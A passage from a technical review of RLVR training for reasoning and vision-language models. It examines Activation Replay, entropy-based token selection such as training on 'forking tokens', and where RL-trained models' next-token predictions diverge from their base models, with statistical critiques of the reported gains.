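| WeMath | 40.7 → 41.8 | 36.8 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 36.7 | 36.9 → 37.6 |
| LogicVista | 43.6 → 44.5 | 49.2 → 51.0 | 46.1 → 49.7 | 52.8 → 54.6 |
| MMMU | 56.7 → 58.7 | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.7 → 60.0 | 59.3 → 63.2 |
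| MMMU-Pro | 41.3 → 41.3 | 39.5 → 40.0 | 41.7 → 42.7 | 49.6 → 51.0 |

Scores rose in 30 of the 32 cells, fell in one and did not change in the other. The average gain over all 32 was 1.4 points. For comparison, RLVR had added 4.0 points to MM-Eureka-7B's score on MathVerse and 5.1 on MathVision.

Xing and colleagues also report gains outside mathematics. In visual search, the intervention raised DeepEyes's score from 53.7 to 56.3 on the 4K version of HRBench and from 53.5 to 53.8 on the 8K version. On VisualProbe, DeepEyes gained 2.6 points on medium problems and 0.5 on hard ones. In one example, DeepEyes was asked about an air conditioner on the left of the picture, but it zoomed in on the one on the right and gave the wrong brand. The intervention corrected both errors. Video-R1, given 16 frames per video, gained between 0.8 and 4.4 points on four benchmarks.

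Xing and colleagues used the direct swap for high-resolution pictures and video, although the tables label all these results "replay". They explain in the supplement to the conference version that learned vectors are too inefficient for such inputs. The 4.4-point gain on Video-Holmes, the largest single-attempt gain in the paper, therefore came from the method they consider weaker. On still images, the methods are closer than the headline suggests. Replay beats the swap by 2.6 and 1.7 points on MathVerse and by 0.5 and 2.1 on LogicVista, but trails it by 0.1 and 0.3 on MathVision.

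Xing and colleagues then measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested four models, with 8 and 16 attempts on MathVision's "mini" set and 2 and 4 on MathVista. Replay raised 14 of the 16 scores. VLAA-Thinker, another RL-trained model, had the largest gain, from 84.5 to 89.5 at 16 attempts. They conclude that replay counteracts a known side effect of RLVR, which can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. But their pass@k table omits the base models, so it doesn't show how much RLVR had narrowed that range or how much of the loss replay reversed. Also, on a multiple-choice problem with five options, 16 blind guesses include the right answer 97% of the time, so simply varying the answers more will raise pass@16.

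Replay takes extra time because a second model, the base model, has to read the image and gradient steps have to optimise the vectors. For MM-Eureka-7B on MathVerse, Xing and colleagues report 0.21 seconds per problem for the base model's reading, 4.43 for the gradient steps and 11.85 for writing the answer. The total is 16.5 seconds, against 12.9 without replay. They print the added latency as 6.64 seconds, but the first two figures sum to 4.64, and another row of the same table is off by one second. Replay also needs additional memory equal to about twice what ordinary inference uses.

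Letting adjacent image tokens share one vector cut the gradient time to 2.82 seconds and gave a score of 47.5, against 47.7 for the full method. Using a lower-resolution image in the first reading gave 48.3. Lower resolution should make the target worse, so either the details of the target hardly matter or random variation moves scores on this benchmark by half a point.

In other comparisons, the model finished sooner with the intervention. MMR1-Math took 0.77 times as long on MathVerse, and DeepEyes took 0.41 times as long on the 8K pictures. Since the intervention itself can only add work, the models must have written less or taken fewer search steps. Xing and colleagues considered whether the gains come from less overthinking, and judged from a few pairs of responses that they don't always. In their main example, VL-Rethinker's responses with and without replay were nearly the same length,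 but only the one with replay was correct.

### How large the gains are beside the noise

The paper gives no error bars. For a score p on n problems, the binomial standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how much the score would typically vary across different samples of similar problems. The usual vision-only test of MathVerse has 788 problems. MathVision has 3,040 problems in its full set and 304 in its mini set, and the paper doesn't say which set the main results use. The last column below treats the scores with and without replay as independent.

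| Gain | Problems | Standard error of the original score | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka-7B on MathVerse, +2.6 | 788 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B on MathVision, +2.9 | 3,040 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, if on the mini set | 304 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The MathVerse gain is about one standard error. The MathVision gain is more than two standard errors on the full benchmark but less than one on the mini set.

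The scores suggest that the models were tested on MathVision's mini set of 304 problems. Seven of the eight MathVision scores in the main results match a whole number of problems out of 304, to one decimal place, while only about 30% of arbitrary scores would. If this inference is right, VL-Rethinker's gain of 2.9 points is nine problems. The same check suggests that only 150 questions were used from MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, since that total fits seven of the eight scores. MM-Eureka-7B's gain of 3.3 points there would be five questions.

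The independent-scores formula overstates the uncertainty, though, because the scores with and without replay come from the same problems. The uncertainty in the gain depends on how many answers changed in each direction. On MathVerse, MM-Eureka solved about 21 more problems with replay. If it gained 21 and lost none, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but if it gained 121 and lost 100, the net gain would be only 1.4 standard errors (21 divided by the square root of 221). Xing and colleagues report only the totals. Many answers could plausibly have changed in both directions, since one different word early in a long solution can change the rest of it.

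The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gain, because noise alone would not raise 30 of 32 scores. But the scores are not fully independent, since the models answer the same problems and at least two of them started from the same base. There was also some selection, as Xing and colleagues tried twelve combinations of threshold and strength on MathVerse for each of three models, and each model's MathVerse score in the main results is the best of its twelve.

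Averaged over the twelve combinations, the gain on MathVerse is 0.95 points for MMR1-Math, 1.3 for MM-Eureka and 0.97 for VL-Rethinker, compared with 2.2, 2.6 and 2.2 in the main results. If the settings made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, with the spread seen in each grid, we would expect the best of the twelve to be about 43.3, 47.9 and 49.5. The reported scores are 43.3, 47.7 and 49.2. The grids therefore support a gain of about one point on this benchmark and give no reason to think the chosen settings are better than the others.

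Even the one-point gain depends on a single run without replay for each model. The scores within each grid have a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points. If scores without replay vary as much, a one-point gain for one model could be luck. All three models show the gain, though, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

Xing and colleagues also tested a fixed entropy threshold, computed on a held-out validation set. Across three benchmarks and two models, it raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the usual threshold, and two of the six scores were lower than the unmodified model's. They nevertheless write in the main text that both ways of setting the threshold perform well.

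### The threshold and the high-entropy control

If confident activations are the ones worth restoring, scores should fall as τ rises and the mask includes more uncertain ones. Xing and colleagues write that small thresholds consistently give better gains. The table averages their MathVerse scores over the three strengths they tried.

| Threshold τ | MMR1-Math | MM-Eureka | VL-Rethinker |
|---|---|---|---|
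| No replay | 41.1 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| 0.2 | 41.8 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 48.4 |
| 0.6 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.1 |
| 0.8 | 42.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |

The averages don't fall steadily. All three models have their best average at 0.4, and only VL-Rethinker does clearly worse at 0.8. MMR1-Math does better at 0.8 than at 0.2, and one of its scores at 0.8 is 43.2, almost equal to its best score of 43.3. The grid doesn't demonstrate that uncertain activations are harmful, but the averages differ by about as much as random scatter would produce, so the scatter could hide a harmful effect.

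The description of the threshold is also inconsistent. Xing and colleagues first write that higher thresholds restrict the number of activations used, but two sentences later they write that a threshold of 0.8 brings in high-entropy activations. Their formula always admits more activations as the threshold rises, so the second statement is correct. They also claim that increasing the strength, α, helps at any threshold, but MMR1-Math's averages at strengths of 10, 20 and 40 are 42.1, 42.2 and 41.8.

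Xing and colleagues ran a more direct test on MM-Eureka-7B by reversing the mask, so that replay pulled only the high-entropy activations toward the base model. The model's score fell from 30.6 to 29.9 on MathVision and from 49.2 to 49.0 on LogicVista, whereas ordinary replay had raised the scores to 31.5 and 51.0. LogicVista has about 450 questions, so the drop there amounts to one question. The drop on MathVision amounts to two questions if the test used the mini set.

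These losses are too small to show that restoring uncertain activations does harm. The gaps between the two masks, 1.6 and 2.0 points, are more informative because they suggest that optimising the input toward just any target is not enough to raise scores. But the comparison is uneven because uncertain activations had shifted less. There was less divergence to reduce, so the input probably changed less.

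### What a swap and an optimised input can show about cause

Unlike the logit lens comparison and the perturbation study, both interventions test how changing the RL-trained model's computation affects its answers. The two interventions support different conclusions, though.

The swap sets chosen activations to known values, so any change in the score, apart from noise, is caused by the swap. But the change could come from the information in the base model's activations or from a mismatch between the new vectors and the layers that process them. In a text-only experiment, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) shows why this calls for extra controls. On 32 math word problems, the researchers copied activations from runs in which a model reasoned step by step into runs in which it did not. This moved the model's predictions toward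 those of the reasoning run. Activations from a different, randomly chosen problem also moved them in that direction, though less strongly, so part of the effect was not specific to the problem being solved. The researchers also tested randomly generated activations.

Xing and colleagues do not report swapping in base-model activations from a different image, which would show whether the activations' content matters, or making random changes of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance moves the scores. Their swap at high-entropy tokens does rule out the idea that base-model activations help wherever they are inserted.

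Replay is harder to interpret because its effects aren't confined to the activations it targets. A vector added to an image token passes through every layer at that position, including layers where the mask is 0, and attention spreads its effects to later patches, the question and the answer. The optimiser makes whatever change to the input best reduces the KL divergence at confident activations, and the better answers might come from side effects of that change. A higher score therefore shows that the model does better on some modified input, and that matching the base model's readings is one way to find that input, but not that RLVR's shift in those readings caused the original errors.

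A stronger version of the experiment would optimise the vectors toward shuffled readings, or toward those of an unrelated model, with the same number of steps and the same final length. It would also report how far the KL divergence fell for each problem. Xing and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing if the divergence fell most on the problems the model newly solved.

An experiment on weights also gives some evidence about where RLVR's benefits lie. In models trained with supervision and then reinforcement learning, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) transplants blocks of layers from the final model into the version from before reinforcement learning. The transplants consistently improved the earlier model, mainly in reasoning and in what the researchers call vision-to-reasoning alignment, the use of visual information in the reasoning. If RLVR improves how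 models use a picture more than how they encode it, restoring part of the old encoding should do little harm. That would fit the near-zero effects of the low-entropy swap, but not the losses from the high-entropy swap, and it would not explain why replay raises scores.

### Changing activations during training

Researchers have also intervened on activations during RLVR training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, and such groups become common when a model keeps producing similar solutions. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) push the model's activations in several directions to get more varied answers.

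Zeng and colleagues compute steering directions from the model's own answers. For each problem that the model has answered both correctly and incorrectly, they pair correct answers with incorrect ones at random. They average the activations over each answer at one layer and subtract the incorrect answer's average from the correct one's. They sort these differences into three clusters and scale the mean of each cluster to length 1 to get a steering direction. The model then writes eight answers to each new problem, two without steering and two with each direction. To steer an answer, they add half the unit vector to the activation at every position, including image tokens. They train the model on all eight answers with GRPO, update the directions as training goes on, and turn steering off when they test the model.

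This raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small multimodal model, from 50.3% with ordinary GRPO to 55.7% on six visual mathematics benchmarks, and from 45.5% to 48.6% on six general visual benchmarks. The best competing variant of GRPO reached 53.0% and 47.7%, respectively. The extra work lengthened each training step by about 7%.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether steering makes answers more diverse, using a fixed copy of the model and 954 training problems. In eight attempts, the model solved 54.1% of the problems at least once without steering and 56.5% with the mixture of directions, a difference of 23 problems. At least one of two answers was correct on 40.5% of problems when the answers came from different directions and on 39.0% when they came from the same direction, although individual answers were equally accurate.

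These directions separate correct from incorrect answers without regard to entropy, so the results neither support nor contradict the claim about confident activations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2026 method, *ReLaX*, also uses the dynamics of hidden states to regulate exploration during training, and was tested on multimodal and text benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues ran the kind of controls that Activation Replay lacks, though only on a text model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

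| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.5% |
| One random direction | 26.7% |
| Correct and incorrect labels shuffled | 27.6% |
| Three random directions | 27.8% |
| Learned directions reversed | 27.9% |
| Learned directions | 30.3% |

Pushing the model away from its correct answers still produced about half of the full gain, so much of the benefit came from simply disturbing the activations. The rest came from the information about which answers were correct. Steering at test time did far less, raising accuracy by 0.3 points for the model trained with ordinary GRPO and by 0.5 points for the model trained with the learned directions.

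## Entropy of generated tokens during RL, and training on the most uncertain fifth

Each generated token, unlike an image token, adds a term to the training objective, so researchers can leave out some of these terms and see whether the model still learns. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University did this in the best-known experiment of this kind, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, training models on only the most uncertain fifth of their generated tokens. The smallest model did as well as it did when trained on all its tokens, and the larger models did better.

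### Forking tokens

The researchers first had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They collected more than a million tokens and computed the output entropy at each one. About half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. If the model is choosing between only two tokens, 0.01 nats means the likelier one has a probability of about 99.9%, and 0.672 nats means a split of about 60 to 40.

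They then averaged the entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The tokens with the highest averages were mostly words that begin a new step or change direction, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". Those with the lowest averages were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. They call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, words such as "first" and "because" had higher entropy than the rest of the text, as did sentences in which the model checked its own work.

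A model that is uncertain between "thus" and "so" may reach the same answer either way, so a list of words doesn't show that the choice at a fork matters. To test whether it does, the researchers varied the temperature, a number T by which the model divides its logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. They set one temperature for the forking tokens, where entropy was above 0.672 nats, and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens hurt accuracy on AIME more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at the forking tokens than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

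Some of this asymmetry follows from how temperature works. If one of two tokens has a probability of 99.3%, halving the temperature raises that to 99.995%, which barely affects the text. Doubling it lowers the probability to 92.4%, so the model picks the wrong word ending or digit about once in 13 such positions. Where the split is 60/40, the same changes give 69/31 and 55/45. High temperatures would therefore cause errors at confident positions, and low ones would change little there, even if the choices at uncertain positions never affected the answer. Accuracy also fell when the model chose the most likely token more often at uncertain positions, which is more informative because it suggests that the variety there has some value.

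### Which positions stay uncertain

The researchers next tracked entropy through the training of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. The finished model generated 16 answers to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers then ran these answers through the base model and several intermediate checkpoints, and marked the 20% of positions where each model was most uncertain.

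When training ended after 1,360 steps, 86.67% of the finished model's uncertain positions were also uncertain for the base model. Two unrelated sets of this size would share about 20%. Most of the decline in overlap came in two drops, though the researchers describe it as gradual. The overlap fell from 98.7% at step 112 to 93.0% at step 160, was still 93.0% at step 800, and fell to about 87.5% soon afterwards. They don't explain either drop.

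This overlap is a poor measure of how far the predictions moved. If the probabilities of two tokens at a position change from 60/40 to 40/60, the entropy stays at 0.673 nats and the position remains in the uncertain set, even though the most likely token has changed and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats.

The researchers also sorted positions into 5% bands by the base model's entropy and averaged the change in entropy in each band. Entropy rose most where it had been highest and barely changed where it had been low. They conclude that RLVR mainly adjusts the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain. (They write of a second plot that fluctuations shrink from the lowest percentile to the highest, which contradicts this conclusion and is probably a slip.) Again, the choice of measure contributes to the pattern. Lowering one of two logits by 1 changes the entropy by 0.11 nats if the tokens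 start at an even split, but by only 0.01 nats if the entropy starts at 0.007, so stable entropy at confident positions doesn't show that the logits there stayed the same.

### Gradients from a fifth of the tokens

For the main experiment, the researchers used DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. They added a single condition to its objective:

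objective = (1/N) · Σ 1[H(t) ≥ τ] · min( r(t)·A, clip(r(t), 0.8, 1.28)·A )

N is the number of tokens in the sampled answers, A is the answer's advantage, and r(t) is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once r(t) has left the range from 0.8 to 1.28. The new part is 1[H(t) ≥ τ], which equals 1 if the token's output entropy H(t) is in the top 20% of its batch (τ is the cutoff) and 0 otherwise.

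They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 math problems, allowing answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each question, and the mean answer length on the six benchmarks.

| Base model | Tokens trained on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Six benchmarks | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
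| | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |

The two larger models were slightly less accurate when trained on 10% of the tokens instead of 20%, while the 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50%. The 32B model's advantage also carried over to programming problems, though its training data were mostly mathematics. When the researchers trained the 8B model on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens, its accuracy fell substantially. They don't show this run for the larger models. They conclude that uncertain tokens account for nearly all of what RLVR adds, and that confident tokens contribute little or even hinder training.

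The evidence that discarding confident tokens improves a model is weaker than the large gains suggest. Eleven points on AIME 2025 is a little over three problems, and the table gives no spread across repeated training runs. The models trained on uncertain tokens also wrote answers 24% to 61% longer. Length itself can affect scores, since extending the limit to 29,696 tokens and continuing training raised the 32B model's score on AIME 2024 from 63.5% to 68.1%. The researchers attribute the gains to exploration, because the models' overall entropy stayed higher with 20% of the tokens than with 10%, 50% or all of them.

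The result for the 8B model is easier to explain. Tokens the model was nearly sure of contribute little to the training update, as He and colleagues showed, so dropping the most confident half of the tokens barely changes the update. We should expect a model trained without them to do about as well.

The researchers list their reliance on Qwen models as a limitation. When they tried Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it solved only about 1% of the training problems, and they had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B before RLVR would work. Training on only the forking tokens then beat training on all tokens again, but they find this comparison less convincing because both scores were so low.

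### A random fifth does almost as well

The main experiments in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* don't include a model trained on a random 20% of its tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, using Qwen3-8B-Base and also DAPO. Their table includes two groups, anchors and explorers, defined by attention rather than output entropy.

| Tokens trained on | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
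|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 |
| Top 20% by output entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 |
| Anchors (20%) | 5.60 | 30.47 | 24.39 | 66.43 | 31.72 |
| Explorers (20%), all runs | 4.62 | 20.18 | 16.82 | 46.79 | 22.10 |

The random fifth scored 0.69 points below the full set, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. In a second setup with less training data, the random fifth scored 42.60 and the full set 43.55.

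Statistically this isn't surprising. The update averages one gradient per token, and the average over a random sample estimates the average over all of them. If V is the mean squared length of a token's gradient, T the number of tokens and p the share kept, the expected squared error of the sampled update is roughly

(1 − p) · V / (p · T)

which comes to 4V/T for a fifth of the tokens. It shrinks as the batch grows. The argument doesn't cover tokens chosen for some property, because their average gradient may differ from that of the rest.

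A model can therefore lose 80% of its training tokens with little harm even if the discarded tokens are as useful as the ones it keeps. That removes one reason to think confident tokens contribute nothing. But it doesn't show that confident tokens could replace uncertain ones, because a random fifth of the tokens still includes a fifth of the forking tokens, or about 4% of all tokens, and training on those may be enough.

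Training on confident tokens alone provides better evidence. When Li and colleagues kept only the 20% of tokens with the lowest output entropy, accuracy stayed close to zero on most benchmarks and the answers became almost empty. This agrees with the run on the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. The model also learned almost nothing from the 20% of tokens that contributed least to the objective, so small gradients may explain why both low-entropy runs failed.

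The top fifth by output entropy matched the full set on average and did best of the five on MATH, but it scored only 1.84% on AIME, about one problem in 30 below the full set. The 8B model in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* showed no such loss, but the two experiments differ. Li and colleagues ranked tokens within each answer instead of across a batch, kept the groups that DAPO normally discards, and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens. Their AIME scores are also far lower throughout. Neither experiment found a clear overall benefit from choosing uncertain tokens at 8B. Training on a random fifth at 14B and 32B would show how much of the gains at those sizes comes from the choice of tokens and how much from using fewer of them.

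### Anchors and explorers

Attention entropy describes how a token's position gathers information from the text before it. If a(j) is the share of attention that goes to position j, and N positions are visible, then

attention entropy = −Σ a(j) · log a(j) / log N

Dividing by log N keeps the value between 0 and 1 however long the text is. A position that attends equally to 10 of 1,000 earlier positions scores 0.33, and one that attends equally to all 1,000 scores 1. Li and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads (the parallel attention units) in layer 20. They called the fifth of each answer's tokens with the lowest scores "anchors" and the fifth with the highest scores "explorers".

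Attention entropy is nearly unrelated to output entropy, with a correlation of −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. Words such as "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to be hard to predict, with attention concentrated on a few earlier positions, while "divide" and "minus" tended to be predictable, with attention spread across many.

Training on anchors was stable, but the model levelled off early and finished 2.7 points below the full set. Training on explorers failed in five of eight runs, with the first signs of collapse at around step 22. Some runs began to give very short answers, and others had sudden jumps in length or slowly lost accuracy. The three surviving runs averaged 35.80, and 12.31 on AIME, more than twice the score for the full set. Leaving out the collapsed runs inflates the average, and Li and colleagues present the figure only as a sign that explorers carry some useful information.

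Li and colleagues also tested whether the way the objective is averaged caused the collapses. Their main runs divided by the number of selected tokens, which gives each one five times the weight it gets when dividing by all tokens, as in the formula from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. Training on explorers produced little learning with the smaller weight and was volatile with the larger one, while training on anchors worked with either. The gradient directions are consistent with these results. Early in training, the anchors' gradient was well aligned with that of the full set, with a cosine of about 0.7, though this later declined. The explorers' gradient was often large, but its direction was unstable.

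"High-entropy" training collapsed here but succeeded in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. These results don't conflict, because "high-entropy" refers to different tokens in each case. Both are evidence against treating all tokens alike. When Li and colleagues kept every token but gradually shifted the weight from anchors to explorers, the average rose from 34.39 to 37.15, and to 37.40 when they measured attention at layer 8. Shifting the weight the other way gave 36.85, so the order mattered little for the average. It mattered more on AIME, where the scores were 9.75 against 3.78.

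### Training value and shift are different quantities

None of these training experiments measured how far the model's predictions moved at each position. A token is valuable for training if its gradient improves the model's answers, regardless of how much the prediction at its own position shifts. Training on only 20% of the tokens can still change the predictions at the other 80%, because all positions share the same weights.

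Image tokens are the extreme case, because their activations shift but they have no training value in this sense. Activations at a generated position can also shift a lot without improving the answer, for example if RLVR teaches the model to write "so" where it used to write "thus".

Even the direction of the change in entropy at forking tokens depends on how training uses them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, ordinary DAPO made uncertain tokens more uncertain. Cheng and colleagues added a bonus to each token's advantage in proportion to its entropy, capped at half the size of the advantage. The bonus could raise an uncertain token's advantage from 1.73 to as much as 2.60 in a correct answer, and from −0.58 to as much as −0.29 in a wrong one. The model used more connecting words and checked its work more often, but its uncertainty at those points fell, which also shrank the bonus. Cheng and colleagues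 report higher accuracy both with a single attempt and with up to 256 attempts.

### Confident tokens in training

Other methods treat confident tokens separately. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a KL penalty at low-entropy tokens where the model could lose its remaining alternatives. The penalty keeps the model's predictions there closer to what they were, and it is stronger for the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. Confident tokens matter in this method because further training could do damage there, even if the model has nothing to learn from them.

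Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, rewarded the model for confidence. Their version of GRPO gives higher rewards to answers with lower average entropy, without checking whether they are correct. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on six benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.7%. Penalising total entropy instead, which also favours short answers, raised it to 60.7%, compared with 62.6% for training with checked answers.

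Much of this improvement doesn't depend on confidence, since a reward for brevity alone reached 63.1%. All the unsupervised runs eventually collapsed, so the researchers reported scores from the checkpoints with peak validation accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start. Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so the reward may mainly have helped it produce solutions it could already find.

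### Overall entropy falls as reward rises

Developers usually monitor output entropy during training as a single average over all the tokens a model writes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this average in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without measures to prevent it, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling almost to zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

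They found that accuracy R and entropy H fit a simple curve:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. They describe the model as trading entropy for reward, but two quantities that change fast and then flatten out will often fit a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. They caution that the relationship may not hold universally, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data.

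Their explanation of the fall starts from how a small change in the logits affects entropy at one position:

change in H ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz(v) )

Here π(v) is the probability of token v, Δz(v) is the change in its logit, and the covariance weights tokens by their probability. If the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. At a 60/40 position, raising the likelier token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.01 nats, and raising the other token's logit by 0.1 increases it by about the same amount. RLVR mostly raises the likelier tokens, because answers the model is more likely to give are also more often correct. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance, measured over whole answers, stayed positive throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy.

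A very small number of tokens dominate this process. At the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 in the top 0.02%. Cui and colleagues excluded 0.02% of tokens from each update, drawn at random from those with high covariance. Entropy stayed higher, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 50.3% for the 32B model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the estimate used to select these tokens wrongly treats different positions as equivalent. The formula compares alternative tokens at one position, whereas Cui and colleagues score each token against the average token in the batch. This objection applies to how they selected the tokens and does not undermine the measured gain.

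Falling entropy seems to conflict with *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, where uncertain tokens became more uncertain. The most likely reason is a difference in clipping range. Cui and colleagues let a token's probability ratio rise to 1.2 in their 11 runs, while DAPO allows 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. When Cui and colleagues tried the higher limit, entropy rose, though training later became unstable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also lists three factors that affect entropy: the clipping threshold, the diversity of the training data, and the number of updates made on each batch of answers after the model has changed from the version that generated them.

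The level of entropy also doesn't reliably indicate accuracy across training methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six variants of RLVR and found that the variants' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. One variant drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, but its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the best variant. Each variant had only one run, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

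Yu and colleagues also separated correct from incorrect answers. Entropy was higher in the incorrect ones for all 12 trained models, and when they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10. This affects how we should read a falling average. If p is the share of correct answers,

H = p · H(correct) + (1 − p) · H(incorrect)

If correct answers average 0.2 nats of entropy and incorrect ones 0.4, then raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26 nats, even if the average for each kind of answer stays the same. Some of the fall that Cui and colleagues observed could come from this larger share of correct answers. But a fall almost to zero also requires the model to become more certain in its correct answers.

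## Where next-token predictions change, and how much of the gain those positions carry

Researchers find where RLVR changes a model's predictions by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same text and comparing their next-token distributions at every position. They can also replace some of one model's tokens with the other model's choices as it generates text, to measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on the positions where the models differ.

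### Most predictions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability ratio rise to 1.28. The other, from the SimpleRL project, was trained with GRPO under tighter limits. Each RL-trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and the researchers ran both that model and the base model over those answers.

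They measured the shift by Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The result doesn't depend on the order of the two models, and it can't exceed 0.693 nats. For small shifts it is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it also tends to be higher at uncertain positions.

On the 2024 problems, divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model's answers and more than 98% in the SimpleRL model's. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end. The kind of word was a poor predictor of where divergence would be high. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions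 with large shifts, but the two models barely differed on most of its occurrences.

These figures depend on how Meng and colleagues measured the divergence. The models wrote their answers with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% of the probability, and the same cut was applied before the divergence was computed. If both models give the same token more than 70%, that token has all the probability after the cut, and the divergence is exactly zero. With two candidate tokens, a fall from 99% to 71% therefore counts as no change, although without the cut it would be 0.09 nats. A fall from 71% to 69% counts as 0.12 nats because the cut no longer removes the second token, although without the cut it would be about 0.0002. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at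 the vast majority of positions. The cut therefore doesn't explain the overall sparsity, but it can change which positions count as shifted.

When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, predictions changed at far more positions than under RLVR, and large divergences were much more common. Supervised training also changed the weights more. In a comparison with equal data and training steps, the total change relative to the size of the weights was 0.35% for supervised training and 0.14% for RLVR. Some of this difference is expected, because a model that imitates another has to take on the other model's wording, whereas a model trained with RLVR learns from answers it wrote itself.

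### Entropy at the positions that change

Meng and colleagues divided the positions at a divergence of 0.1 nats. Most positions below that threshold had low entropy. Above it, the RL-trained SimpleRL model's shifts were mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, while the RL-trained DAPO model's shifts covered a wide range of entropy, including positions where the base model had been confident.

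The clipping limit seems to account for at least part of this. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO under two upper limits, 1.2 and 1.28. Training with the higher limit changed predictions at more positions, and the model had been confident at a larger share of them. The largest shifts were bigger with the lower limit.

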